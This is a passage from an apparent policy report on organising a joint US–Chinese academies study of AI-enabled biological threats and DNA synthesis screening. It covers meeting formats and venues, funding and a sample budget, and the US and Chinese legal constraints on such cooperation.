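A workshop would be the quickest format, because the National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to committees that only plan workshops, and neither the participants nor the two academies would have to agree on findings. Either side could still stop it by refusing permission to travel. A workshop summary has little authority, but the National Academies promise that it will accurately reflect what speakers said. This protects the record, though it may make Chinese speakers more cautious.

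A single joint report would have the most authority, because scientists from both countries would have agreed on the evidence and the advice. It need not take much longer than a short statement. Victor Dzau, then president of the National Academy of Medicine, announced the commission on embryo editing on 24 January 2019, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘CRISPR babies’ prompt review of international gene-editing guidelines* (2019). The academies published its report on 3 September 2020, just over 19 months later. NTI and CACDA produced their list of priorities about 22 months after their first meeting, and INHR's working group took about 19 months to produce its recommendations.

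The comparison slightly favours the commission, because its organisers had begun work before the announcement and no government had to approve the text. But it suggests that even a short text can take a long time, especially when experts meet only once or twice a year. A US-Chinese report would probably take two years or more, and either side could waste all of that work by refusing to publish.

Parallel national studies would reduce this danger. The academies would first agree on the questions, a glossary and the kind of evidence to collect. Each would then appoint its own committee, follow its own rules and write its own report. Afterwards, a few members from each committee would write a joint summary of where the two reports agreed, where they differed and why.

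With separate studies, the American report would still appear if Beijing blocked the summary. The Chinese committee could meet its officials' demands without involving the National Academies, and the American committee could follow its normal review. Separate studies are also practical for synthesis screening, because each committee would need to understand its own country's companies, laws and customers.

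Two studies would cost more than one, though, and they might not match. The Chinese report might never be published, leaving the summary based on evidence that American readers could not check. The academies should agree beforehand that neither will sign a summary of an unpublished report. They would also have to keep the summary short and limited to the two reports, because any new findings would need another review on the American side.

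The National Academies could not simply use their current study of AI-enabled threats as the American half of the joint project, because the study's sponsor has already agreed to its task and would have to consent to any substantial change. But the joint project could use the study's report as evidence once it is published.

Parallel studies are the best compromise for a first attempt. They would have less authority than a single report but more than a workshop, and a political dispute would be less likely to end all the work.

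### Where to meet

Washington is convenient for American officials, AI companies and the National Academies' staff, but much less so for Chinese participants. The vice president of Tianjin University could not travel to the 2019 meeting there, so a colleague gave his talk. Yuan Zhiming was also unable to travel to the Galveston workshop.

Beijing has recently been a workable choice. The NTI dialogue met there in November 2025, weeks after talks there on the digital economy. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials and experts at those talks discussed contentious matters, including semiconductors, and still agreed on a text. Chinese officials can attend easily, which may help with approvals. However, some American scientists would not want to take their laptops to China, and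 CAS members might speak less freely with officials nearby. Critics in Congress would also compare any meeting there with the workshop in Wuhan.

Meeting in a third country, as the academies did in Budapest, avoids most of these problems. Singapore is a strong candidate. Its government organised an international scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026, and experts from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Geneva is convenient because many biosecurity experts already go there for meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention. INHR's working group met alongside those meetings and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai, which gave its members another reason to travel. The drawbacks of a third country are the cost and that everyone needs permission to travel, though a foreign conference may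 be easier to justify than a trip to Washington.

Online meetings are cheap and avoid visas. Teran, a consultant to NTI, described two online working groups that together involved more than 50 experts. But Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so someone always has to work late or start early. People are also less frank when they cannot tell who else is listening. Online meetings are good for agreeing on questions, checking translations and dividing up the drafting, but the committee should meet in person to settle disagreements.

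In most situations, it makes sense for the academies to meet in a third country and do the routine work online.

| If this is the position | Work through | Choose this format | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both academies are interested, but CAS has no permission to agree on findings | The subcommittee and CAS | Workshop on synthesis screening | Singapore or Geneva, after an online meeting to settle the questions |
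| CAS may study the question, but its superiors insist on approving its text | The subcommittee and CAS, with a committee in each country | Parallel studies and a joint summary | Each committee at home, with joint sessions in a third country |
| Beijing agrees in advance to outside review and to publication without political edits | Both academies, with a shared oversight board | Single joint report | Mostly in a third country, with visits to Washington and Beijing |
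| CAS declines, but will let individual scientists take part | The National Academies | American study with Chinese members | Online and in a third country |
| Either government objects to direct work between the academies | The IAP's biosecurity working group | Workshop, then a short set of principles | Trieste or Geneva |
| Neither academy can take part | NTI and CACDA | Continued dialogue and statements | Beijing, a third country or online |

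## Paying for it

The simplest way to pay for parallel studies is for each academy to cover its own costs. A private foundation would probably have to fund the American half, because the law limits what some federal agencies can do with China and President Trump has threatened to cut off the National Academies' federal money. Chinese state money would fund the Chinese half. The American half might cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million over two years, mostly for staff.

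Separate budgets would also help if the academies later chose to produce a single report, because CAS scientists could join its committee more easily if CAS were not a sponsor.

### Who has paid before

The National Academy of Sciences paid for part of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The Department of Defense and the Army Research Office paid for the rest under an army contract. According to the National Academies, President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the department to commission the study. That order has since been rescinded, so a new study could not rely on it.

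Private money has paid for most of the other recent work. The National Academies describe the sponsor of their China subcommittee only as "Private: Non Profit". The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations supported the National Academy of Medicine's August 2026 workshop.

Funding from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, made the INHR recommendations possible. INHR says the money went to its American parent organisation and paid for the dialogue on military AI, which led to the group on AI and biology. This let Founders Pledge support talks with Chinese experts without making a grant to anyone in China. A sponsor of the American academies could do the same.

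None of these acknowledgements gives an amount. A prospective sponsor could look up the army contract in the federal spending database, and American charities have to list their larger grants in public tax returns. But the total cost of a dialogue would be a poor guide to the cost of a study, because dialogues have no independent review and need fewer staff.

The Department of Energy paid for the nuclear security glossary nearly 20 years ago, and it is the clearest example of federal money for a joint text with Chinese scientists. An agency could still have good reasons to pay for a similar project on DNA screening, but it would first have to get past several rules that did not exist then.

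### American limits on public money

These rules mostly restrict what federal agencies may fund and do not stop a private foundation from paying American scientists to meet Chinese ones. The descriptions below of the executive order, the health agency's policy and the two bills with acronyms for names come from general knowledge, as does the later account of Chinese funders and law, so the academies' lawyers would need to check the current texts.

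**The Wolf Amendment** is the best known of the rules and one of the narrowest. Congress has renewed it every year since 2011. The fiscal year 2026 version (Congressional Record, 2026) applies only to NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Neither may use its funds to work "bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorises it. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

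The word "bilaterally" in Wolf's law allows meetings with many countries. When NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference in California in 2013, Wolf wrote to say that they had misread the law. But a joint study by the American and Chinese academies would plainly be bilateral, even if it added one scientist from Singapore.

NASA or OSTP can still go ahead with an activity if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must send the certification to the FBI and the appropriations committees of both houses at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place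 and time. An agency could meet these conditions for a workshop on how DNA companies check their customers, but it would be harder to certify two years of committee meetings whose agendas have not been written yet.

The amendment matters to the academies because NASA is one of their main sponsors. It also affects OSTP officials, who are among the people most likely to use the study because Trump's 2025 order on biological research made their office responsible for new rules on DNA screening. They could read the published report, but they would need legal advice before joining a session with the Chinese committee.

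Congress passed the 2026 version by large majorities in January, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, and agencies now face a funding deadline of 11 December. Temporary spending laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the amendment is probably still in force. The amendment does not cover the National Science Foundation, another major sponsor of the academies, which only has to tell Congress every quarter about its employees' official trips to China.

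The May 2025 executive order on the safety and security of biological research deals with laboratory work. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", along with other life sciences research there that could reasonably threaten public health or national security. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years, and the government can also hold the scientist's employer responsible.

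The order does not cover a committee that reads papers and questions DNA companies. But the phrase "could reasonably threaten" leaves a lot to an official's judgement, and the White House missed its 2025 deadline for a detailed policy. An American university lawyer would probably advise against any joint experiment with pathogens, even one the scientists thought harmless.

The same month, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped approving new "subawards" to foreign institutions because it could not track the money well enough. Subawards had let an American university pass part of its NIH grant to a foreign partner. NIH then designed a replacement in which the foreign partner receives its own award, linked to the American one. A CAS institute would now have to persuade NIH to fund it directly, and it seems unlikely to succeed while the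 CAS institute in Wuhan is under a ten-year ban on federal money.

Keeping each side's money separate would not entirely avoid NIH's rules. If Chinese scientists do a significant part of an NIH-funded project, the American grant-holder needs NIH's approval even when no money leaves the United States. Travelling abroad to consult colleagues does not require this approval.

**The Pentagon's list of problematic institutions** comes from Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act. Defence officials use the list to judge whether scientists applying for research money have worrying foreign ties. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported that the July update named 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions.

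The list does not forbid anyone to attend a meeting, but it has had wide effects on American universities. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, audited 30 universities and counted more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list, according to the official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. A professor at one of the audited universities might have to turn down a place on the committee even if a foundation was paying. The academies should therefore check every Chinese member's employer against the list before announcing any names.

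Congress considered two other measures for the defence act it passed in December 2025. One of them, the BIOSECURE Act, became part of it and will stop agencies and their grant-holders from using federal money to buy equipment or services from certain Chinese biotechnology companies, probably including BGI. The ban takes effect in stages. A committee could still question BGI about its screening, but a laboratory with a federal grant could not use the grant to order DNA from BGI to test that screening.

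The SAFE Research Act would have done more damage. The House of Representatives wanted to deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions controlled by a foreign adversary, including by co-writing a paper. Congress left it out of the final act. If its supporters try again and succeed, American scientists could lose their own federal grants for signing a joint summary with CAS. Private sponsorship of the project would not protect them, because the penalty would apply to the individual scientist.

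| Rule | Status | Meeting | Paper study | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Probably still in force under temporary funding | Stops NASA and OSTP unless they certify it | Stops NASA and OSTP unless they certify it | Stops NASA and OSTP, and certification is unlikely |
| May 2025 executive order | In force, with some details unsettled | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops federal money for dangerous work in China |
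| NIH rules on foreign partners | In force | Does not stop it | Stops subawards to China | Stops subawards to China; needs approval even if China pays its own share |
| Pentagon list | Updated in July 2026 | Does not stop it, but may deter members | May stop defence money if a listed institution takes part | Probably stops defence money if a listed institution takes part |
| BIOSECURE Act | Law, taking effect in stages | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops federally funded purchases from listed companies |
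| SAFE Research Act | Not law | Would probably deter American members | Would put members' own grants at risk | Would put members' own grants at risk |

The rules still allow the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation to sponsor a study of DNA screening, but an official who did so would be taking a career risk for a project that the White House had not asked for. Bloomberg Government's *White House Plan to Vet Grants Puts Climate Science in Jeopardy* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the administration proposed giving agencies more power to align grants with its priorities. Even if a federal agency agreed to sponsor the study, the academies would have to plan for it to withdraw.

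### The National Academies' own finances

The US academies are poorly placed to absorb that risk. Their operating arm, the National Research Council, spent $189 million in 2025, down from $205 million the year before. *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) reports that spending on the council's direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 percent. The money it passes on to others, for example as fellowships, rose by 12 percent.

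The council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. It spent 27 percent less money from the National Science Foundation in 2025 and 20 percent less from NASA, but 10 percent more from the Department of Energy. A spokesperson for the academies warned that these spending figures don't measure cancelled contracts, since one contract can pay for several years of work.

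Some of the financial trouble predates the Trump cuts. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. The National Academy of Sciences achieved a surplus of $3.6 million in 2025, but did so by freezing hiring, controlling spending and collecting almost four times as much in members' dues.

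The council has merged its five divisions into two centres, and Mervis (2025) reported in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* that up to a fifth of its boards might close. This reorganisation could directly affect a joint study, because losing any of the three units behind the 2025 AI report would leave the academies with fewer staff who know the subject or the Chinese scientists.

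In July 2026, Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the US National Academies from federal funding, days after the academies published a report on climate change and extreme weather (Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*). Either measure would normally bar an organisation from new contracts and grants across the federal government. Suspension is temporary while officials investigate, and debarment usually lasts up to three years.

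The dispute was still unsettled at the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026). David Robbins of the law firm Jenner & Block said that cases like this, which officials are supposed to decide on the evidence, get complicated when a president appears to have already reached a conclusion.

Debarment would not stop a foundation from paying for a study with CAS, but it would still hurt the academies, which need enough income to keep experienced staff between projects. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even work funded largely by private money. A sponsor should ask who will run the study and what happens to the grant if those people leave.

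The possible effect on the academies' other income may be a bigger obstacle to a project with China than any of the rules. The academies have hired a lobbying firm to improve their standing in Washington. A $1.5 million study would be a small part of their work, and their leaders might reasonably decide it was not worth another fight with Congress while far larger sums were at stake.

### Chinese money

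CAS has an easier source in its own funds for the advisory studies its members write for the Chinese government. These funds would suit the Chinese half of a parallel study well. CAS also has money for international cooperation, which could pay for travel.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China is a less obvious choice. It mainly supports basic research, though it also funds some work on policy and management. For joint projects with foreign scientists, it usually wants an agency in the other country to choose the same project and pay that country's scientists. It used to run such a programme with NIH. No American agency seems likely to offer a matching grant for this study, so the foundation would be more useful for separate Chinese research, such as a study of how well screening software recognises sequences that AI has redesigned.

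China's Ministry of Science and Technology has larger programmes, including some for projects agreed between governments. A grant from one of them would probably depend on the US-China science agreement and would make the study official business. It would also give the ministry a claim to see the results early. Each additional ministry that pays would have a reason to ask for changes.

Chinese money would not make the Chinese report independent, since CAS would be paying for advice to the government that funds it. The National Academies have often been in a similar position, but their rules keep sponsors away from drafts. The joint summary should name the sponsors of both reports and say who was allowed to read each one before publication.

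### What the foreign organisations law means for American foundations

An American foundation might want to pay CAS directly, especially if Chinese funds were slow to arrive. It should be cautious, because a Chinese law has governed the activities of foreign non-governmental organisations in mainland China, including foundations and think tanks, since January 2017. The police are in charge of registration.

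A foreign foundation has two legal ways to work in China. It can open a registered office, which needs a Chinese government body as its sponsor, or it can carry out a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner such as a public institution. For a temporary activity, the partner gets the necessary approvals and files the plans with the police at least 15 days before the start, and the money goes through a bank account that the authorities can inspect. A foundation with neither a registered office nor a filed temporary activity may not pay a Chinese organisation or individual to act for it.

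CAS could probably serve as the partner for a temporary activity. But a two-year study would outlast one filing, and the police would have a say in a biosecurity project that already needed several other approvals. Some Chinese scientists would also not want to explain to their superiors why an American foundation was paying them to discuss weaknesses in China's DNA companies. The Chinese group in the nuclear talks turned down foreign foundation money long before this law existed.

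The National Academies themselves may have more freedom. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese scientific or academic bodies to other state rules. If the academies fall within that exception, they could hold a working session with CAS in Beijing without registering as a foreign organisation. A Chinese lawyer would need to advise on whether the exception still applies when a private foundation pays the academies' bills.

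It would be cleaner for the American foundation to pay only the National Academies, and for the National Academies to pay only for Americans. Meeting in Singapore would also keep the foundation's activity outside mainland China.

### A sample two-year budget

The following budget is illustrative, not an estimate from either academy. It assumes parallel studies, with a committee of ten and three staff on each side. Each committee meets four times in its own country, and eight people from each side travel to two joint sessions in Singapore. Committee members receive travel expenses but no fee, which is normal for the National Academies.

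The figure for American staff costs comes from the accounts Zhang reported. If all of the council's spending is either direct work or money passed on to others, the changes of 14 and 12 percent imply about $134 million of direct work in 2025, or $134,000 for each of 1,000 staff. Dividing the whole $189 million gives $189,000 each, which is too high because it includes the money passed on. Both figures include some meeting and office costs, so neither is a salary. The other prices are assumptions.

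| Item | Calculation | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 people for 2 years, at $134,000–189,000 a year each | $804,000–1,134,000 | Not priced |
| Meetings at home | 4 meetings, 10 members, $1,500 a trip | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Travel to Singapore | 2 sessions, 8 people, $4,000 a trip | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Rooms and interpreters in Singapore | 2 sessions at $20,000, split equally | $20,000 | $20,000 |
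| Translation | 75,000 words at 20 cents | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Review, editing and publication | Lump sum | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Legal advice | Lump sum | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Reserve | 10 percent | $106,000–139,000 | $26,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.17–1.53 million** | **About $285,000, plus staff** |

The Chinese column leaves out staff costs because CAS would probably use people already on its payroll. The other figures in the column use American prices, so they may be too high.

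Staff make up at least three-quarters of the American costs before the reserve, while the Singapore sessions make up only 6 to 8 percent. Replacing those sessions with video calls would therefore save little money.

Delay would be much more expensive. If Chinese officials took an extra year to approve the joint summary, keeping the American staff on would cost another $400,000 to $570,000. The reserve would cover about three months of that. The National Academies should plan to publish their own report first, then keep one person working part-time on the summary until it is approved.

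A foundation could also start smaller, with a single workshop in Singapore and one American staff member working on it for a year. At the same prices, this would cost the American side about $190,000 to $250,000. Before paying for a full study, the foundation could see whether CAS was able to send the right people.

### Do the funders set the agenda?

Any funder will face questions about its motives. Republicans in Congress have already attacked the US academies over private money. In April 2026, Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, led a letter complaining that sponsors of the academies' extreme weather study, including the Bezos Earth Fund, were known for "progressive environmental leanings". Other lawmakers alleged in *Letter to Secretary Duffy and Director Vought*, from Rep. Burlison's office, that groups behind climate lawsuits had funded the people who wrote a chapter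 in a guide for judges.

Many of the foundations that pay for work on AI and biological risk do so because they already believe the risk is serious. A critic could say that they would never fund a committee likely to find otherwise, and that adding Chinese partners makes the problem worse.

Critics would have a point about the choice of subject, because sponsors help decide what the academies study. The committee behind the 2025 report thanked the Department of Defense for its "guidance in forming the scope". This is not improper, since a sponsor has to know what it is paying for. But if foundations fund only studies of deliberate misuse, no study of laboratory accidents gets done, however fair each report is. Independent reviewers cannot fix this, because they have to accept the question the study was set.

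The academies' rules on drafts, outside review and members' interests protect the findings much better. The 2025 report is some evidence that these rules work, since its military sponsor might have welcomed a more frightening account of AI than the committee gave.

Those safeguards depend partly on confidentiality. House Republicans have asked for information about the extreme weather committee, and the academies consider that information confidential. If the lawmakers got it, Chinese scientists would have reason to worry that their comments in a closed session might end up in a congressional report.

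Sponsor disclosure is the weakest part of the current arrangement and the easiest to fix. "Private: Non Profit" does not adequately describe who pays for work with China, even if the sponsor is respectable. For a joint study, the National Academies should publish the sponsor's name, the amount and the agreed task before the committee first meets. They should also look for two or three sponsors with different interests, such as a health charity and a foundation concerned about AI, and refuse money from companies that sell DNA or AI models.

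The academies could also contribute some of their own money, as the National Academy of Sciences did in 2025. Even a tenth of the budget, around $150,000, would make it harder to argue that they took up the subject only because someone else was paying.

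## Legal clearance in both countries

Private money would free the academies from the conditions on federal grants, but other laws would still apply. American rules limit what US scientists may share with Chinese colleagues, and Chinese rules limit what those colleagues may send, say and sign. A study based on published material would probably not need an American licence, and would probably need mostly internal approvals in China. It would need much more legal work if it used unpublished AI models or human genetic data, or if the participants wanted to keep some results secret.

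The academies' lawyers would need to check the descriptions below of Chinese law, the American data rule's thresholds, controls on model weights, and visa and border practice, because these descriptions come from general knowledge.

### The science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979. It provides a general framework for work between government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that about 30 agency protocols and 40 smaller agreements accompany it. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. That December, the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

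The renewed version is much narrower. Earlier versions explicitly covered universities and students, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, while the new one covers only work between governments in the hard sciences. A US official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) earthquake sensor data as an example. Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in a Chinese state magazine, adds climate, oceanography and influenza data collection.

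The State Department says the US-China science agreement does not support the development of "critical and emerging technologies", which include AI according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* shows that biotechnology is also on the White House's list of such technologies. An official could still argue that a study of how DNA companies check their orders develops neither technology and belongs under public health, but a government agency from each country would have to take part.

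The National Academies are private, so the agreement neither authorises nor forbids their work with CAS. The two governments agreed that neither should arbitrarily detain or harass people over work under the agreement, or ban them from leaving the country. But an American on an academy committee could not rely on that promise.

CSIS suggests that private institutions publicly endorse the agreement and say they will follow its principles, such as transparency and reciprocity. An endorsement would not give anyone legal protection, but the academies would lose nothing by making one. It might help CAS, because the Chinese government always took the old agreement as support for scientific cooperation in general.

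The academies probably should not ask a US agency to join the study to bring it under the agreement. The agency would face the stricter review within the US government that the South China Morning Post reported, and the agreement would not override any of the laws below. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), from Mark Cohen's blog China IPR, calls it a low-level agreement that ranks beneath both countries' laws. Cohen also found that the Chinese version translates "regulations" with a word for a weaker kind of rule, and he fears that minor Chinese rules could therefore undo the agreement's terms on who owns inventions. The academies should have a lawyer compare the English and Chinese versions of anything they sign.

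### American export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export controls. They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a scientist can "release" technology just by talking or writing to a foreigner, in the United States or abroad. A conversation with a Chinese scientist in Washington can therefore count as an export to China.

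Published information is exempt, as are the results of fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The two committees could also exchange draft chapters, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018) treats a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author for publication as published.

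The exemption depends on the researchers being free to publish, so a finding they choose to withhold as an information hazard can become subject to export controls. They would not always need a licence to share it, since much ordinary technical information can go to China without one. But the details a careful committee would most want to withhold, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen, are among the most tightly controlled.

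Requiring Chinese approval of the text could cause a similar problem. The regulations permit a few kinds of review before publication, such as a sponsor checking that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's secrets, but they do not mention review by a foreign government. If the American members agreed that officials in Beijing could block the report, a cautious lawyer might conclude that the work no longer counted as fundamental research. Parallel studies would avoid this, as would a single report from which CAS could withdraw its name without stopping publication.

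The exemption covers the results of the research, but Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns that equipment, software and proprietary information used in a project may remain controlled.

Lawyers and compliance officers do not all read the exemption the same way. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exemption does not cover research outside the United States or work with organisations on government blacklists. The BIS text contains neither limit. The university may be cautious, or it may be thinking of the separate, stricter rules on military technology, which its guidance also discusses. A committee that plans to meet in Singapore should first settle with its members' universities whether the exemption covers the meeting.

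### The Entity List

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, and BIS refuses many applications.

CAS as a whole does not appear to be on the list, but several of its institutes are. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's journal of official notices, BIS added the CAS Institute of Physics, a CAS quantum laboratory, the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, and the University of Science and Technology of China, which CAS runs, in May 2024. BIS added the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics in January 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), and the National Time Service Center that September.

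None of these is a biology institute. The Institute of Computing Technology, an obvious CAS partner for testing AI models, has probably been on the list since 2022, and other institutes may be on it too. The academies should check the list for every institute's English and Chinese names shortly before inviting anyone.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries* (2021) reported that BIS had added the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes to the Entity List for using biotechnology to support the armed forces, including to create "brain-control weaponry". The programme for the academies' 2017 workshop in Wuhan included a speaker from the military's medical research academy, so the organisers of a new study could not simply invite the same participants.

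The Entity List restricts what Americans can send to listed institutes, but it doesn't stop them from meeting scientists who work there. Published papers fall outside the regulations, so an American scientist could discuss one with a colleague from a listed institute. She would have to check whether she needed a licence before giving him unpublished software. In practice, many universities would tell her to avoid the meeting.

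The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 may soon extend the restrictions to any organisation that is at least half owned by listed bodies. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) links the delay to trade talks with China. While the rule is suspended, the controls generally apply only to organisations on the list, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

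If the Affiliates Rule returns, it would cover a company that a listed CAS institute half owns. It should not cover a CAS biology institute just because CAS also runs a listed physics institute, since the rule extends only to organisations that a listed body owns. But ownership inside a state academy may be hard to document. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), exporters who cannot work out who owns an organisation may need a licence.

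### The American rule on personal data

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 limits Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. It covers human genomes, health records, fingerprints, precise locations and financial details, according to UNC's *Department of Justice Data Rule*. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted, according to Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program*. It applies to human genome data on more than 100 Americans and health records on more than 10,000.

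The rule bans "data brokerage" with China and puts conditions on certain vendor, employment and investment agreements, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*. Data brokerage mainly means selling or licensing data. In one of the rule's examples, the ban apparently doesn't cover two co-authors who swap genomic data without payment, but in another it covers a Chinese grant that requires an American to hand over data. This is one more reason for each academy to pay its own costs, though a cautious university might still refuse to share the data.

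Lawyers disagree about an exemption for federally funded work. The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, exempts transactions "conducted pursuant to a grant, contract, or other agreement" with the US government. The University of Illinois Chicago takes this to mean that federally funded research is exempt. The University of Rochester thinks the grant itself must direct or authorise the transfer to the Chinese recipient. Neither reading would exempt a study that a foundation pays for.

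Holding the meeting in Washington would not help either. Rochester warns that bringing someone to the United States to receive the data could count as evading the rule.

A study of DNA screening does not need human genomes. The rule covers human data, so it does not apply to viral genomes, and national totals of DNA orders contain no personal details. The committees should refuse any list of individual customers that a company offers.

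### Chinese laws on biology and genetic data

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research there, and they must first get approval for the work or register it. The National Academies therefore could not run such an experiment in Beijing themselves, though a CAS institute could.

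A study that only involves reading papers and questioning DNA companies would probably not need this approval, because it is not biotechnology research in the ordinary sense. But the law is so broad that several ministries could reasonably ask to be consulted.

Separate Chinese rules protect human genetic resources, which include blood and tissue samples and the genetic information from them. Foreign organisations may not collect samples in China by themselves, but they can do research with a Chinese partner, usually after approval from the National Health Commission, which took over this role from the science ministry in 2024.

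Before a Chinese partner gives genetic information to foreigners, it has to report the plan and file a copy of the data. If the data include the genomes of more than 500 people, officials must also review the security risk. If the two academies wanted to exchange the genomes of 200 Americans and 200 Chinese, the American genomes would exceed the Justice Department's threshold, while the Chinese partner would have to report the plan and file a copy but would probably not need the security review.

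### Chinese laws on data and secrets

Three more laws govern data: the Cybersecurity Law (2017), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). Anyone who wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a government security assessment. The term means data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, and this could include much of what a biosecurity committee might want to read.

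Rules issued in March 2024 made it easier to send research data out of China. Organisations no longer have to treat data as important unless officials have told them to or published a notice. Data from academic cooperation can also leave the country without an assessment if it contains no personal information and no important data. This exemption is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American one for fundamental research, and a simple study of DNA screening should fit within it. Its weakness is that officials could later decide that a particular data set is important.

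China's Data Security Law forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. A US court order for such data could therefore force a Chinese member to break the law of one country or the other. Each academy should keep its own evidence in its own country and share only what it has cleared.

China's secrecy laws are more worrying because their limits are unclear. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. The Anti-Espionage Law, widened in July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" without defining those terms.

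A Chinese official might treat a table of Chinese DNA companies that fail to check their customers as a security matter, even if an American committee considers it ordinary evidence. Chinese members would face the greatest danger because, unlike the American members, they live in China. American members should not interview companies or collect data in China on their own. They should use only material that the Chinese committee has cleared in writing, even though this will leave gaps that the committees must acknowledge in the joint summary.

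### Permission to travel and sign

A CAS scientist who travels on official business normally needs the employer's permission, based on an invitation, a purpose and fixed dates. The employer may also check slides and papers for secrets before they go abroad. Signing a joint summary for CAS would need permission from higher up. A last-minute programme change to accommodate a new speaker might seem minor to Americans but could require new approval.

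Chinese scientists in the United States may also have obligations in China. The *China Scholarship Council Subsidized Study Abroad Agreement*, a contract for scholars on Chinese state funding that CSET has translated, requires them to follow their embassy's instructions on booking a return ticket and to register when they get back. The American committee should ask its junior Chinese staff about such contracts before giving them confidential drafts.

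### Visas and borders

Visa officers can send applications from scientists in sensitive fields for extra checks that last weeks or months. A 2020 order by President Trump bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Visa problems kept Yuan Zhiming from attending the 2018 Galveston workshop.

A visa does not guarantee entry. In June 2025, US border officers in Detroit questioned a doctoral student from a university in Wuhan about packages she had posted to a laboratory at the University of Michigan. The packages contained undeclared biological material related to roundworms. Prosecutors accused her of smuggling and lying to the officers. She pleaded no contest, spent about three months in jail, and had to leave the country. Roundworms are an unlikely weapon, but the case shows why nobody on a joint committee should carry or post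 samples.

Americans also risk being barred from leaving China. TRT Balkan reported in 2025 that China had imposed exit bans on two Americans, a banker and a US Commerce Department employee, and quoted an expert who said it was unclear how anyone becomes a target. Neither case involved an academic meeting, so the risk to a visiting biologist is probably low, but a traveller can do little to reduce it.

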